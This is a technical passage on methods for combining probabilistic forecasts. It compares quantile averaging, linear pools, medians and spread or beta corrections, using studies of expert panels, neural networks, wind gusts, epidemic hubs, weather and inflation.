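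A forecast is fully calibrated, or auto-calibrated, if outcomes follow a particular distribution whenever the forecaster issues it. A further theorem shows that, under the same mild conditions, a quantile average of auto-calibrated members is never auto-calibrated. In Krüger's example with three signals, the quantile average has an expected variance of 3.5, between the pool's 4.2 and the squared error of 2.8. In Krüger's simulations, equally weighted quantile averaging had a CRPS only about 1% better than the equally weighted pool's, whether or not the three forecasters were equally accurate.

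### Overconfident experts

The linear pool's extra width can be useful when members are overconfident. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, argues that quantile averaging removes too much of this width. The variance of a quantile average never exceeds the members' average variance, however far apart their central estimates are.

Cooke tested the methods on 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 questions from their fields. The researchers knew the true answers. For each study, a statistical test compared the stated probabilities with the outcomes.

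| Method | Studies that failed at the 5% level | Studies that failed at the 0.1% level | Average informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile average | 28 | 15 | 1.03 |
| Equally weighted pool | 2 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Pool weighted by past performance | 3 | 1 | 1.01 |

Informativeness measures how concentrated the distributions are. The studies had about 12 questions each, so the tests could detect only large errors, which makes the 28 failures more striking. Cooke could not predict the failures from the number of experts or questions. In a study of oil prices, the pool passed with a p-value of 0.88, while the quantile average failed with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

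Averaging quantiles also gave worse central estimates. The typical (geometric mean) relative error was 63% for the average of the experts' medians and 43% for the pool's median. As with the river models, one extreme forecast can move the average of the medians much further than the pool's median.

Krüger's theorems suggest a reply: the pool's extra width is harmful when members are calibrated. Most of Cooke's experts weren't, since only 26% passed the same test individually at the 5% level. The results are therefore strong evidence against quantile averaging for overconfident expert panels, but little evidence about calibrated models. The two simple averages also scored almost the same on Cooke's measure of overall performance, which multiplies the p-value by informativeness, with 0.15 for the pool and 0.14 for the quantile average.

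Lichtendahl and colleagues compared the quantile average with the linear pool on forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better both when the pool was underconfident and when it was overconfident. They point out that the quantile average may have a better shape even when the pool is already too narrow.

Cooke does recommend quantile averaging for interpolation. Suppose an expert gives distributions for the width of a pollution plume 10 km and 20 km downwind, and we want one for 15 km. Uncertainty normally grows with distance, but a pool of the two distributions can be wider than the one for 20 km. The two distributions describe different quantities, so the difference between their centers isn't uncertainty about the width at 15 km.

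### Tests on neural networks

Networks that differ only in their random seed seem a good case for quantile averaging, because much of the difference between them is training noise. Schulz and Lerch compared it with the linear pool for three types of network:

- one whose output is the center and width of a bell-shaped density;
- one whose output is a smooth quantile function, built from Bernstein polynomials;
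- one whose output is a histogram, with a probability for each range of values.

They simulated data, so they knew the best possible forecast. In the first scenario, the outcome was a linear function of five predictors plus normal noise whose size also depended on the predictors. In the second, the function was nonlinear and the noise was skewed. For each scenario they trained 40 networks of each type on 6,000 cases, tested combinations of 2 to 40 of them on 10,000 more, and repeated the experiment 50 times.

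Besides the pool and the plain quantile average, they tried three adjusted quantile averages. The first adds a constant to every quantile, the second multiplies every quantile by a factor, and the third does both. They estimated the adjustments from separate data.

They took the gap in CRPS between a typical single network and the best possible forecast, and measured improvement as the share of that gap the combination closed.

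| Network output | Normal noise | Skewed noise |
|---|---|---|
| Normal density | Quantile averaging better: up to 12.5%, against at most 2.5% for the pool | Pool better |
| Smooth quantile function | Quantile averaging better, by a smaller margin | Both similar, up to 16% |
| Histogram | Plain quantile average and pool equal; some adjusted versions much better | Quantile averaging better |

The 12.5% result comes from a favorable case. The noise was normal, so preserving the normal shape was right, and the individual networks were nearly calibrated. Their intervals were slightly too narrow, as we would expect if the intervals did not account for the networks' training errors. For this type of network, the plain quantile average did better than any of the adjusted versions.

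With skewed noise, the networks that issue normal densities produced forecasts with the wrong shape, and quantile averaging preserved that shape. This may be why the linear pool performed better, although its intervals were the widest and their coverage was further from the correct level. No combination corrected the miscalibration for all three types of network.

The histograms were much too wide in the first scenario, with intervals more than twice as long as those of the best forecast. The pool and the plain quantile average couldn't correct this, but multiplying the quantiles by an estimated factor did. Even then, the histogram networks remained less accurate than the other two types.

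Schulz and Lerch also applied the methods to wind gusts in Germany, using data from their earlier comparison of forecasting methods, *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021). The networks used a 20-member weather ensemble to predict gusts at 175 stations, with data from 2010 to 2015 for fitting and validation and data from 2016 for testing. They trained 100 networks of each type for each of four forecast times up to 18 hours ahead. They combined between 2 and 40 networks, drawn at random, and repeated the draw 20 times for each number of networks.

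For the networks that issue densities or smooth quantile functions, the pool improved the CRPS of a typical single network by up to 1.6%. This is a share of the whole CRPS, so it isn't comparable with the percentages from the simulations. Quantile averaging did better than the pool for all three network types, and the versions that added a constant to the quantiles did best. The gains were largest for the histogram networks, which had more systematic errors to correct. The added constants improved the CRPS but made the median forecasts more biased, probably because the average gust was somewhat weaker in 2016 than in the validation year.

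In both the simulations and the wind data, most of the improvement came from the first 10 networks, and there was little beyond 20. The method of combination generally didn't change which type of network was best, so Schulz and Lerch advise improving the individual networks first. They recommend quantile averaging only for ensembles whose members use the same model and data. They suggest that a pool with several peaks may better represent the possible scenarios if the members use different models or data.

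### Epidemic forecasting hubs

Epidemic forecasting hubs combine forecasts from many research teams. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run the influenza project FluSight since 2013, and the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began in April 2020. Teams usually submit quantiles at 23 levels from 1% to 99%. A hub can average these directly, but to use the linear pool it must first reconstruct each team's whole distribution, including the tails beyond the 1% and 99% quantiles.

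The format of the submitted forecasts can therefore determine how they are combined. In the software of Shandross and colleagues, the default function averages the numbers teams submit. This produces a quantile average if teams submit quantiles, but a linear pool if they submit probabilities of categories such as "high" and "very high" hospitalization.

Many hubs also need protection against bad submissions. In the earlier example of a unit error, four river models forecast N(8, 1) and the fifth forecast N(800, 1). Unlike the pool, the quantile average, N(166, 1), gives almost no probability to the river levels near 8 that the other four models forecast. Taking the median of the five quantiles at each probability level gives N(8, 1), so the error has no effect.

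With medians, it mostly doesn't matter whether we combine the curves horizontally or vertically. If there are an odd number of continuous, increasing curves, the middle curve at any point is the same whether we count from left to right or from bottom to top. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that taking the median of the cumulative probabilities is equivalent, under certain conditions, to combining the quantiles. It also shows that the median is better calibrated than the pool when the experts are independent and well calibrated.

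Shandross and colleagues compared the methods on FluSight forecasts of weekly hospital admissions in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons. The data included forecasts for one to four weeks ahead from 42 models by 25 teams. The weighted interval score in the table approximates the CRPS from a limited set of quantiles, and lower scores are better.

| Method | Weighted interval score | Mean absolute error | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
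|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of quantiles | 18.2 | 27.4 | 60% | 92% |
| Linear pool | 19.7 | 27.9 | 71% | 99% |
| Mean of quantiles | 20.2 | 29.6 | 60% | 89% |
| FluSight baseline model | 22.9 | 29.3 | 60% | 88% |

The pool's forecasts were too wide, but they did slightly better than ordinary quantile averaging, which had the least accurate point forecasts. The choice between normal and lognormal tails for the pool made almost no difference. The median did best overall, and the FluSight hub used a median for its ensemble. However, the pool's one-week-ahead forecasts were better than the median's at several times of rapid change in the second season, because its wide intervals included outcomes that the median's intervals missed.

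Shandross and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every hub, and that the choice should depend on the forecast target, the purpose and how the individual models behave. A hospital planner who mainly wants to avoid surprises may prefer the pool, while someone who needs an accurate central forecast may prefer the median.

### Choosing by quantile level

A hub can use different methods for different parts of the distribution. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, studied forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the US and found that the better method often changed gradually across quantile levels. In Utah, for example, quantile averaging was better in both tails and the pool was better in the middle, while in Arkansas the reverse was true.

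Their method, radial averaging, combines the members' cumulative distributions along sloping lines.

1. Choose a focal point on the graph, for example at the bottom right corner.
2. Draw rays from that point across the members' curves. Rays to the lower ends of the curves are nearly horizontal, and rays to the upper ends are nearly vertical.
3. Find where each ray crosses the members' curves and average the coordinates of the crossings. These averages form the combined distribution.

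With this focal point, the method is close to quantile averaging at low probabilities and to the linear pool at high ones. The method can use up to three focal points to allow more changes of direction, and the position of one determines the positions of the others. Yu and colleagues use past scores to choose that position from a grid. An earlier method, angular averaging, uses parallel lines with one slope for the whole distribution.

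The result can be narrower than the quantile average or wider than the pool, depending on the focal points.

Yu and colleagues tested the methods on forecasts from one to four weeks ahead for the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and the whole country. They used the first 42 of 84 weeks for the initial fit and the rest for testing, and updated the fit as new data arrived. The next table shows improvements over the linear pool in quantile loss averaged over the 23 levels.

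| Method | US total | 17 locations with most deaths | 17 locations with fewest deaths | All locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | 12.5% | −7.2% | −5.7% | −4.5% |
| Angular averaging | 9.3% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Radial averaging | 11.1% | 2.3% | 5.1% | 4.0% |

Quantile averaging was the best method for the national total but worse than the pool for most groups of states, even though all the forecasts came from the same hub. The pool's 95% intervals were nearly twice as wide as the quantile average's. The pool was also less well calibrated at most levels, so a forecast can be better calibrated and still have a worse average score.

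Radial averaging improved modestly on the pool in every group. Its advantage was less consistent for longer forecasts, and at three and four weeks ahead it improved on the pool by less than 1% in the locations with the most deaths. Rare extreme forecasts from one team also hurt its results in a few states, and Yu and colleagues suggest removing outliers before averaging. They didn't compare radial averaging with the median, which did best in the influenza study.

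Fakoor and colleagues instead stay with quantiles and let each member's weight vary with the probability level, so a model that predicts extremes well can count for more in the tails. In their most flexible version, a neural network also makes the weights depend on the predictors, and each combined quantile uses the members' quantiles at every level. This version performed very well across 34 datasets, especially when the outcome was fairly predictable. Because the weights vary by level, the combined 60% quantile can fall below the 50% quantile. Sorting the quantiles into increasing order fixes this, and Fakoor and colleagues prove that it never increases the total quantile loss.

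## Correcting the spread of the averaged density

Quantile averaging narrows the combined forecast by a fixed rule. One can instead keep the linear pool and use past outcomes to estimate how much to narrow or widen it. Gneiting and Ranjan study two such corrections.

### Rescaling each member's density

The spread-adjusted pool multiplies the width of every member's density by the same factor c before averaging. If member i has density fᵢ and median μᵢ, the combined density is

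g(y) = (1/c) Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(μᵢ + (y − μᵢ)/c).

The method scales each density about its median by a factor c before averaging. A c below 1 makes each density narrower, and c = 1 gives the ordinary linear pool. Weather forecasters introduced the method as an ad hoc remedy after noticing that pools of calibrated normal densities were too wide. In one of their studies, estimates of c ranged from 0.65 to 1.03.

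For normal members, the variance of the spread-adjusted pool is c² times the members' average variance, plus their disagreement. In the example of two forecasters with one rain gauge each, the members' variance is 2, the expected disagreement is 0.5 and the squared error of the pool's mean is 1.5. For the pool's variance to match the squared error on average, 2c² + 0.5 must equal 1.5, which gives c = 0.71. The PIT variance is then 0.085, close to the ideal 0.083.

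The factor c doesn't change the disagreement between members, which limits how narrow the pool can get. As c approaches zero, each density shrinks to a spike at its median, and the PIT of a simple average of two members can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. If more than two thirds of outcomes fall between the two medians and the rest split evenly on either side, the variance of these PITs is below 1/12, so the pool is overdispersed even in this limit.

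A shared bias causes a similar problem. If the river always peaks below every model's median, the pool's PIT is always below 1/2, whatever c is. A variable between 0 and 1/2 has a variance of at most 1/16, so the PIT variance of the spread-adjusted pool can't reach 1/12.

### Transforming the pooled probabilities

The beta-transformed pool corrects the pool's cumulative distribution F instead of the members' densities. The corrected distribution is

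G(y) = B(F(y)),

where B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, α and β. The beta density b(u) is proportional to u^(α−1)(1 − u)^(β−1), and by the chain rule the corrected density is

g(y) = f(y) × b(F(y)).

With α = β = 1, b equals 1 everywhere and the correction leaves the forecast unchanged. If α and β are equal and above 1, b peaks in the middle, so the correction raises the density near the center of the forecast and lowers it in the tails. Making α and β unequal also shifts the forecast toward higher or lower values, which can correct a bias.

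With α = β = 2, for example, B(u) = 3u² − 2u³. The pool of the two river models, N(7, 1) and N(10, 1), gives a 75% chance that the river will stay below 10 m. The correction raises this to 84%, so the chance of a flood falls from 25% to 16%. The effect is proportionally much larger in the tail, where the chance of passing 12 m falls from 1.1% to 0.04%.

Gneiting and Ranjan prove that the beta-transformed pool can reach a PIT variance of 1/12, even with equal weights, if the distributions are continuous and cover the same range of values. As α and β approach zero, G flattens and the PITs all move toward one value, so their variance approaches zero. As α and β grow, G approaches a step function. If the step is at the median of the outcomes, half of the PITs move toward 0 and half toward 1, so their variance approaches 1/4. The variance changes continuously between these extremes, so some α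 and β must give 1/12.

A forecast with the correct spread can still be centered in the wrong place. When both gauges read 2, the pool gives a 24% chance of a level above 3 m, but the correct chance is 84%. Spread adjustment with c = 0.71 changes the forecast to N(2, 1) and lowers the chance to 16%, so it makes the forecast worse on such days. A beta transformation with α = β > 1 also moves the probability further from 84%.

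### Centered and Gaussian pools

The centered pool of Knüppel and Krüger shifts each member's density so that its mean equals the pool's mean, then averages the shifted densities. It has no parameters to estimate apart from the weights. The shift removes the disagreement between the members' means, so the pool's variance equals the members' average variance. If the members' variances are right on average, this halves the excess variance, which was twice the expected disagreement.

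For the river models, the centered pool is N(8.5, 1), the same as the quantile average, so it is just as unsuitable when the models describe rival scenarios. If the members' widths differ, the centered pool is somewhat wider than the quantile average. For the airport temperatures, its variance is 2.5, compared with 2.25.

Knüppel and Krüger compared these methods, with equal weights, in their study of US inflation from 1976 to 2018. They re-estimated the corrections each quarter from all earlier outcomes, starting with as few as ten. The table shows average log scores.

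| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 3 quarters ahead | 5 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1.391 | 1.534 | 1.669 |
| Centered pool | 1.396 | 1.521 | 1.656 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 1.399 | 1.504 | 1.650 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 1.411 | 1.509 | 1.660 |
| Centered and spread-adjusted | 1.406 | 1.495 | 1.641 |

For forecasts one quarter ahead, every correction made the score slightly worse. All of them improved it at longer horizons, but neither the spread-adjusted nor the beta-transformed pool was significantly better than the centered pool under this score. Knüppel and Krüger suggest there may have been too little data to estimate the extra parameters well.

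Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, propose a Gaussian pool for forecasts of the date of the first hard freeze in and around Norway. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The method converts each member's cumulative probability to a normal quantile, averages the quantiles, and then shifts and rescales the result:

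G(y) = Φ([Σᵢ wᵢ Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(y)) − μ]/σ).

Past outcomes determine μ, which corrects bias, and σ, which corrects spread. In the gauge example, equal weights with μ = 0 and σ = 0.87 give a calibrated normal distribution with the pool's mean and a variance of 1.5. Cunen and colleagues prove that this pool can also always reach a PIT variance of 1/12. For small training sets, they replace the outer Φ with a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails.

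Gneiting and Ranjan show that a similar formula for yes-or-no events can recover evidence that averaging loses. Suppose both gauge forecasters give a 69% chance that the river will be above its seasonal norm. The correct chance given both gauges is 92%, and the formula produces exactly that if each member's weight is √2 instead of 1/2.

### Recalibrating the members first

A linear pool of different calibrated members is always too wide, so recalibrating each member before averaging guarantees excess spread.

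Recalibrating the members helps when their own faults are the main problem. In the earlier example, the outcome is N(0, 1) and the members issue N(0, 2) and N(0, 3). Correcting each member turns both into N(0, 1), and because they no longer differ, their average is exactly right. Gneiting and Ranjan expect recalibration to help when all the members are too wide, when all are too narrow, or when their errors in width differ a lot, and some of their simulations support this. A single factor c can't narrow one member while widening another. They considered a separate factor for each member, but found that it tends not to help unless the widths are very different.

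When ensemble members issue only point forecasts, a linear pool is of little use until each member has a density. A forecaster can fit these densities, average them and then correct the spread of the average.

Allen and colleagues combine and recalibrate in one step. They sort each weather model's runs and estimate separate weights for the lowest run, the second lowest and so on. If a model's runs are too close together, its highest and lowest runs can get more weight. On the Swiss wind forecasts, this method was 10 to 18% more accurate than a linear pool with fitted weights and 20 to 30% more accurate than equal weights. *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (Matano and Irie, 2026) also lets the weights vary across the range of outcomes, and corrects each member's bias and width.

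### Simulated data, Seattle temperatures and share prices

Gneiting and Ranjan tested both corrections on the three datasets they used to show how pooling affects calibration. They chose the weights and the correction together to give the best log score on past data.

| Data | Measure | Best member | Linear pool | Spread-adjusted | Beta-transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Log score | 1.992 | 1.922 | 1.892 | 1.886 |
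| Simulation | PIT variance | 0.085 | 0.066 | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| Seattle temperature | Log score | 2.041 | 2.010 | 1.961 | 1.960 |
| Seattle temperature | PIT variance | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.072 |
| S&P 500 returns | Log score | −3.458 | −3.469 | −3.470 | −3.470 |
| S&P 500 returns | PIT variance | 0.081 | 0.079 | 0.083 | 0.084 |

(The log scores for returns are negative because daily returns are small fractions, so their densities are far above 1.)

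In the simulation, Gneiting and Ranjan fitted the methods to 500 cases and tested them on 500 more. The estimate of c was 0.78, and both corrections brought the PIT variance close to 0.083.

Even so, the corrected pools were far from the best possible combination, which is a normal forecast based only on the three forecasters' means. It has a variance of about 2.05 and an expected log score of 1.78. The beta transformation closed only about a quarter of the gap between the uncorrected pool's score and this one. The optimal forecast gives the three means weights that add up to about 1.5, which neither correction allows.

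For the Seattle temperatures, the beta transformation improved the pool's log score by 0.050, more than the pool's 0.031 advantage over its best member. But the PIT variance rose only from 0.057 to 0.072. The members' densities were somewhat too wide in the test period, and a correction estimated on the 500 training days couldn't account for that.

The method of Raftery and colleagues, which estimates the weights and the width of the bell curves together, had almost the same log score, 1.963. Its bell curves were 0.71 to 0.80 times as wide as the members' separate densities, consistent with the estimated c of 0.77.

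Every method gave a weight of zero to ETA, one of the eight members. ETA and another member, GFS, both used starting conditions from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, so their forecasts were highly correlated, and the methods gave the combined weight to GFS, the more accurate of the two. The least accurate member in the training period, the Australian one, still got a weight of about 8% in both corrected pools.

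The uncorrected pool gave GFS 39% of the weight, compared with about 30% in the corrected pools, and gave the Australian member none. This is probably because adding a member that differs from the others also widens an uncorrected pool. The corrections offset this widening, so the weights can spread over more members.

The share-price test had the most data, with 4,133 training days and 4,298 test days, but the corrections improved the log score by only 0.001. One member modeled changes in volatility, and the other modeled how each day's return depends on the previous day's. A single model with both features scored −3.473, a larger improvement on the pool than the corrections gave.

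### How much a correction can gain

The corrected density at the outcome is f(y) × b(F(y)), and F(y) is the pool's PIT. A correction therefore improves the log score by ln b(PIT). Wu and Griffin use this to derive a limit on the expected gain. If the pool's PITs have density π, the expected gain is

∫ π(u) ln b(u) du.

Because the log score is proper, this gain is largest when b = π. Its maximum is ∫ π(u) ln π(u) du, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PIT distribution from the uniform distribution. If the pool is nearly calibrated, this maximum is close to zero. A badly chosen b makes the score worse.

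This explains most of the difference between the three tests. The largest possible gain is 0.048 if the PITs follow a beta distribution with α = β = 1.5, but only 0.003 if α = β = 1.1. The estimates of α and β were between 1.4 and 1.5 for the simulation and the Seattle temperatures. They were about 1.1 for share prices, where one member had most of the weight and the pool was already nearly calibrated.

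### Short records

Estimating a correction requires past forecasts and outcomes, so it can't be done for a new ensemble. Gneiting and Ranjan accept that the plain linear pool may be the best method when data are scarce. For expert panels with no track record, they suggest choosing c by judgment, below 1 if the experts are probably calibrated and 1 if they are probably overconfident.

Flexible corrections need longer records. Wu and Griffin compared the beta transformation with a spline, a curve made of several joined pieces, which can correct PIT histograms with several peaks. They applied both to a pool of four models of US inflation, using quarterly data from 1961 to 2014. The uncorrected pool tended to predict too much inflation and failed three of four tests of uniform PITs, but it passed all four after every correction.

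The log scores improved less than the calibration. A fixed beta correction, which Wu and Griffin re-estimated regularly from all past outcomes, improved the log score by 0.032 per quarter. The fixed spline made it worse by 0.045, probably because it had 13 parameters to estimate from at most 150 PITs. Neither change was statistically significant.

### Corrections that change over time

A correction can also go out of date, because the members, their weights and the variability of the outcome all change. Wu and Griffin therefore adjust the correction after every outcome, moving its parameters in the direction that would have most improved the latest log score. They run five versions that adapt at different speeds, from not at all to rapidly, and average them with weights based on recent performance.

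This adaptive method still needs several outcomes before it can detect a change. A second version adds a neural network that sets an initial correction based on features of the current pool's shape, such as its width, skewness and tail length. The adaptive method then corrects the remaining errors.

Wu and Griffin tested the methods on simulated series of about 2,000 periods. The pool's weights also followed recent performance. The table shows the average improvement in log score per period over the uncorrected pool.

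| Fault in the pool | Correction | Fixed | Adaptive | Adaptive with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually too wide | Beta | 0.069 | 0.053 | 0.129 |
| Always too narrow | Beta | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Always biased | Beta | 0.104 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| PITs have three peaks | Beta | 0.002 | −0.010 | 0.007 |
| PITs have three peaks | Spline | 0.080 | 0.058 | 0.117 |
| Members alternate between close agreement and wide disagreement | Beta | 0.025 | 0.116 | 0.143 |

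When the fault was constant, the fixed correction was best because it used the whole record, whereas the adaptive ones kept adjusting to noise. The adaptive method without the network beat the fixed correction in only one of the seven scenarios (last row). In that scenario, the faults in the two regimes largely canceled over the whole record, so the fixed correction barely changed the forecast.

The network's main advantage was that it responded quickly. When the members began to disagree widely, its gain rose to about 0.2 in the first period, while the other methods gained almost nothing for at least 30 periods. Because each adaptive correction depends on recent PITs, the corrected PITs can become correlated over time.

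The corrections helped less on real data. Wu and Griffin combined 32 models of monthly returns for nine currencies against the US dollar, using data from 1990 to 2020. The pool was already close to calibrated for most currencies, and no correction significantly improved its log score for any currency. The fixed spline worsened the log score by about 0.04 for the Norwegian krone and the Canadian dollar.

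The 90% intervals of forecasts from Bayesian predictive synthesis contained up to 96% of the outcomes. Adaptive beta corrections to these forecasts significantly improved the log score for the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen, by up to 0.05 per month.

For US inflation, the adaptive beta correction improved the log score slightly less than the fixed one over the full test period, but it significantly improved the 95% intervals, by about 9% on a score that rewards narrow intervals and penalizes misses. Over a shorter test period of 100 quarters, the fixed beta correction worsened the pool's log score by 0.068 and the fixed spline worsened it by 0.133, while the adaptive beta correction improved it by 0.015, which was not significant. This is some evidence that fixed corrections go out of date, although it comes from a single series.

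Wu and Griffin also describe a 2024 study by van der Meer and colleagues, who updated a beta-transformed pool of wind-power forecasts after each outcome. The updated pool outperformed the best fixed combination, even though the researchers chose that combination with hindsight.
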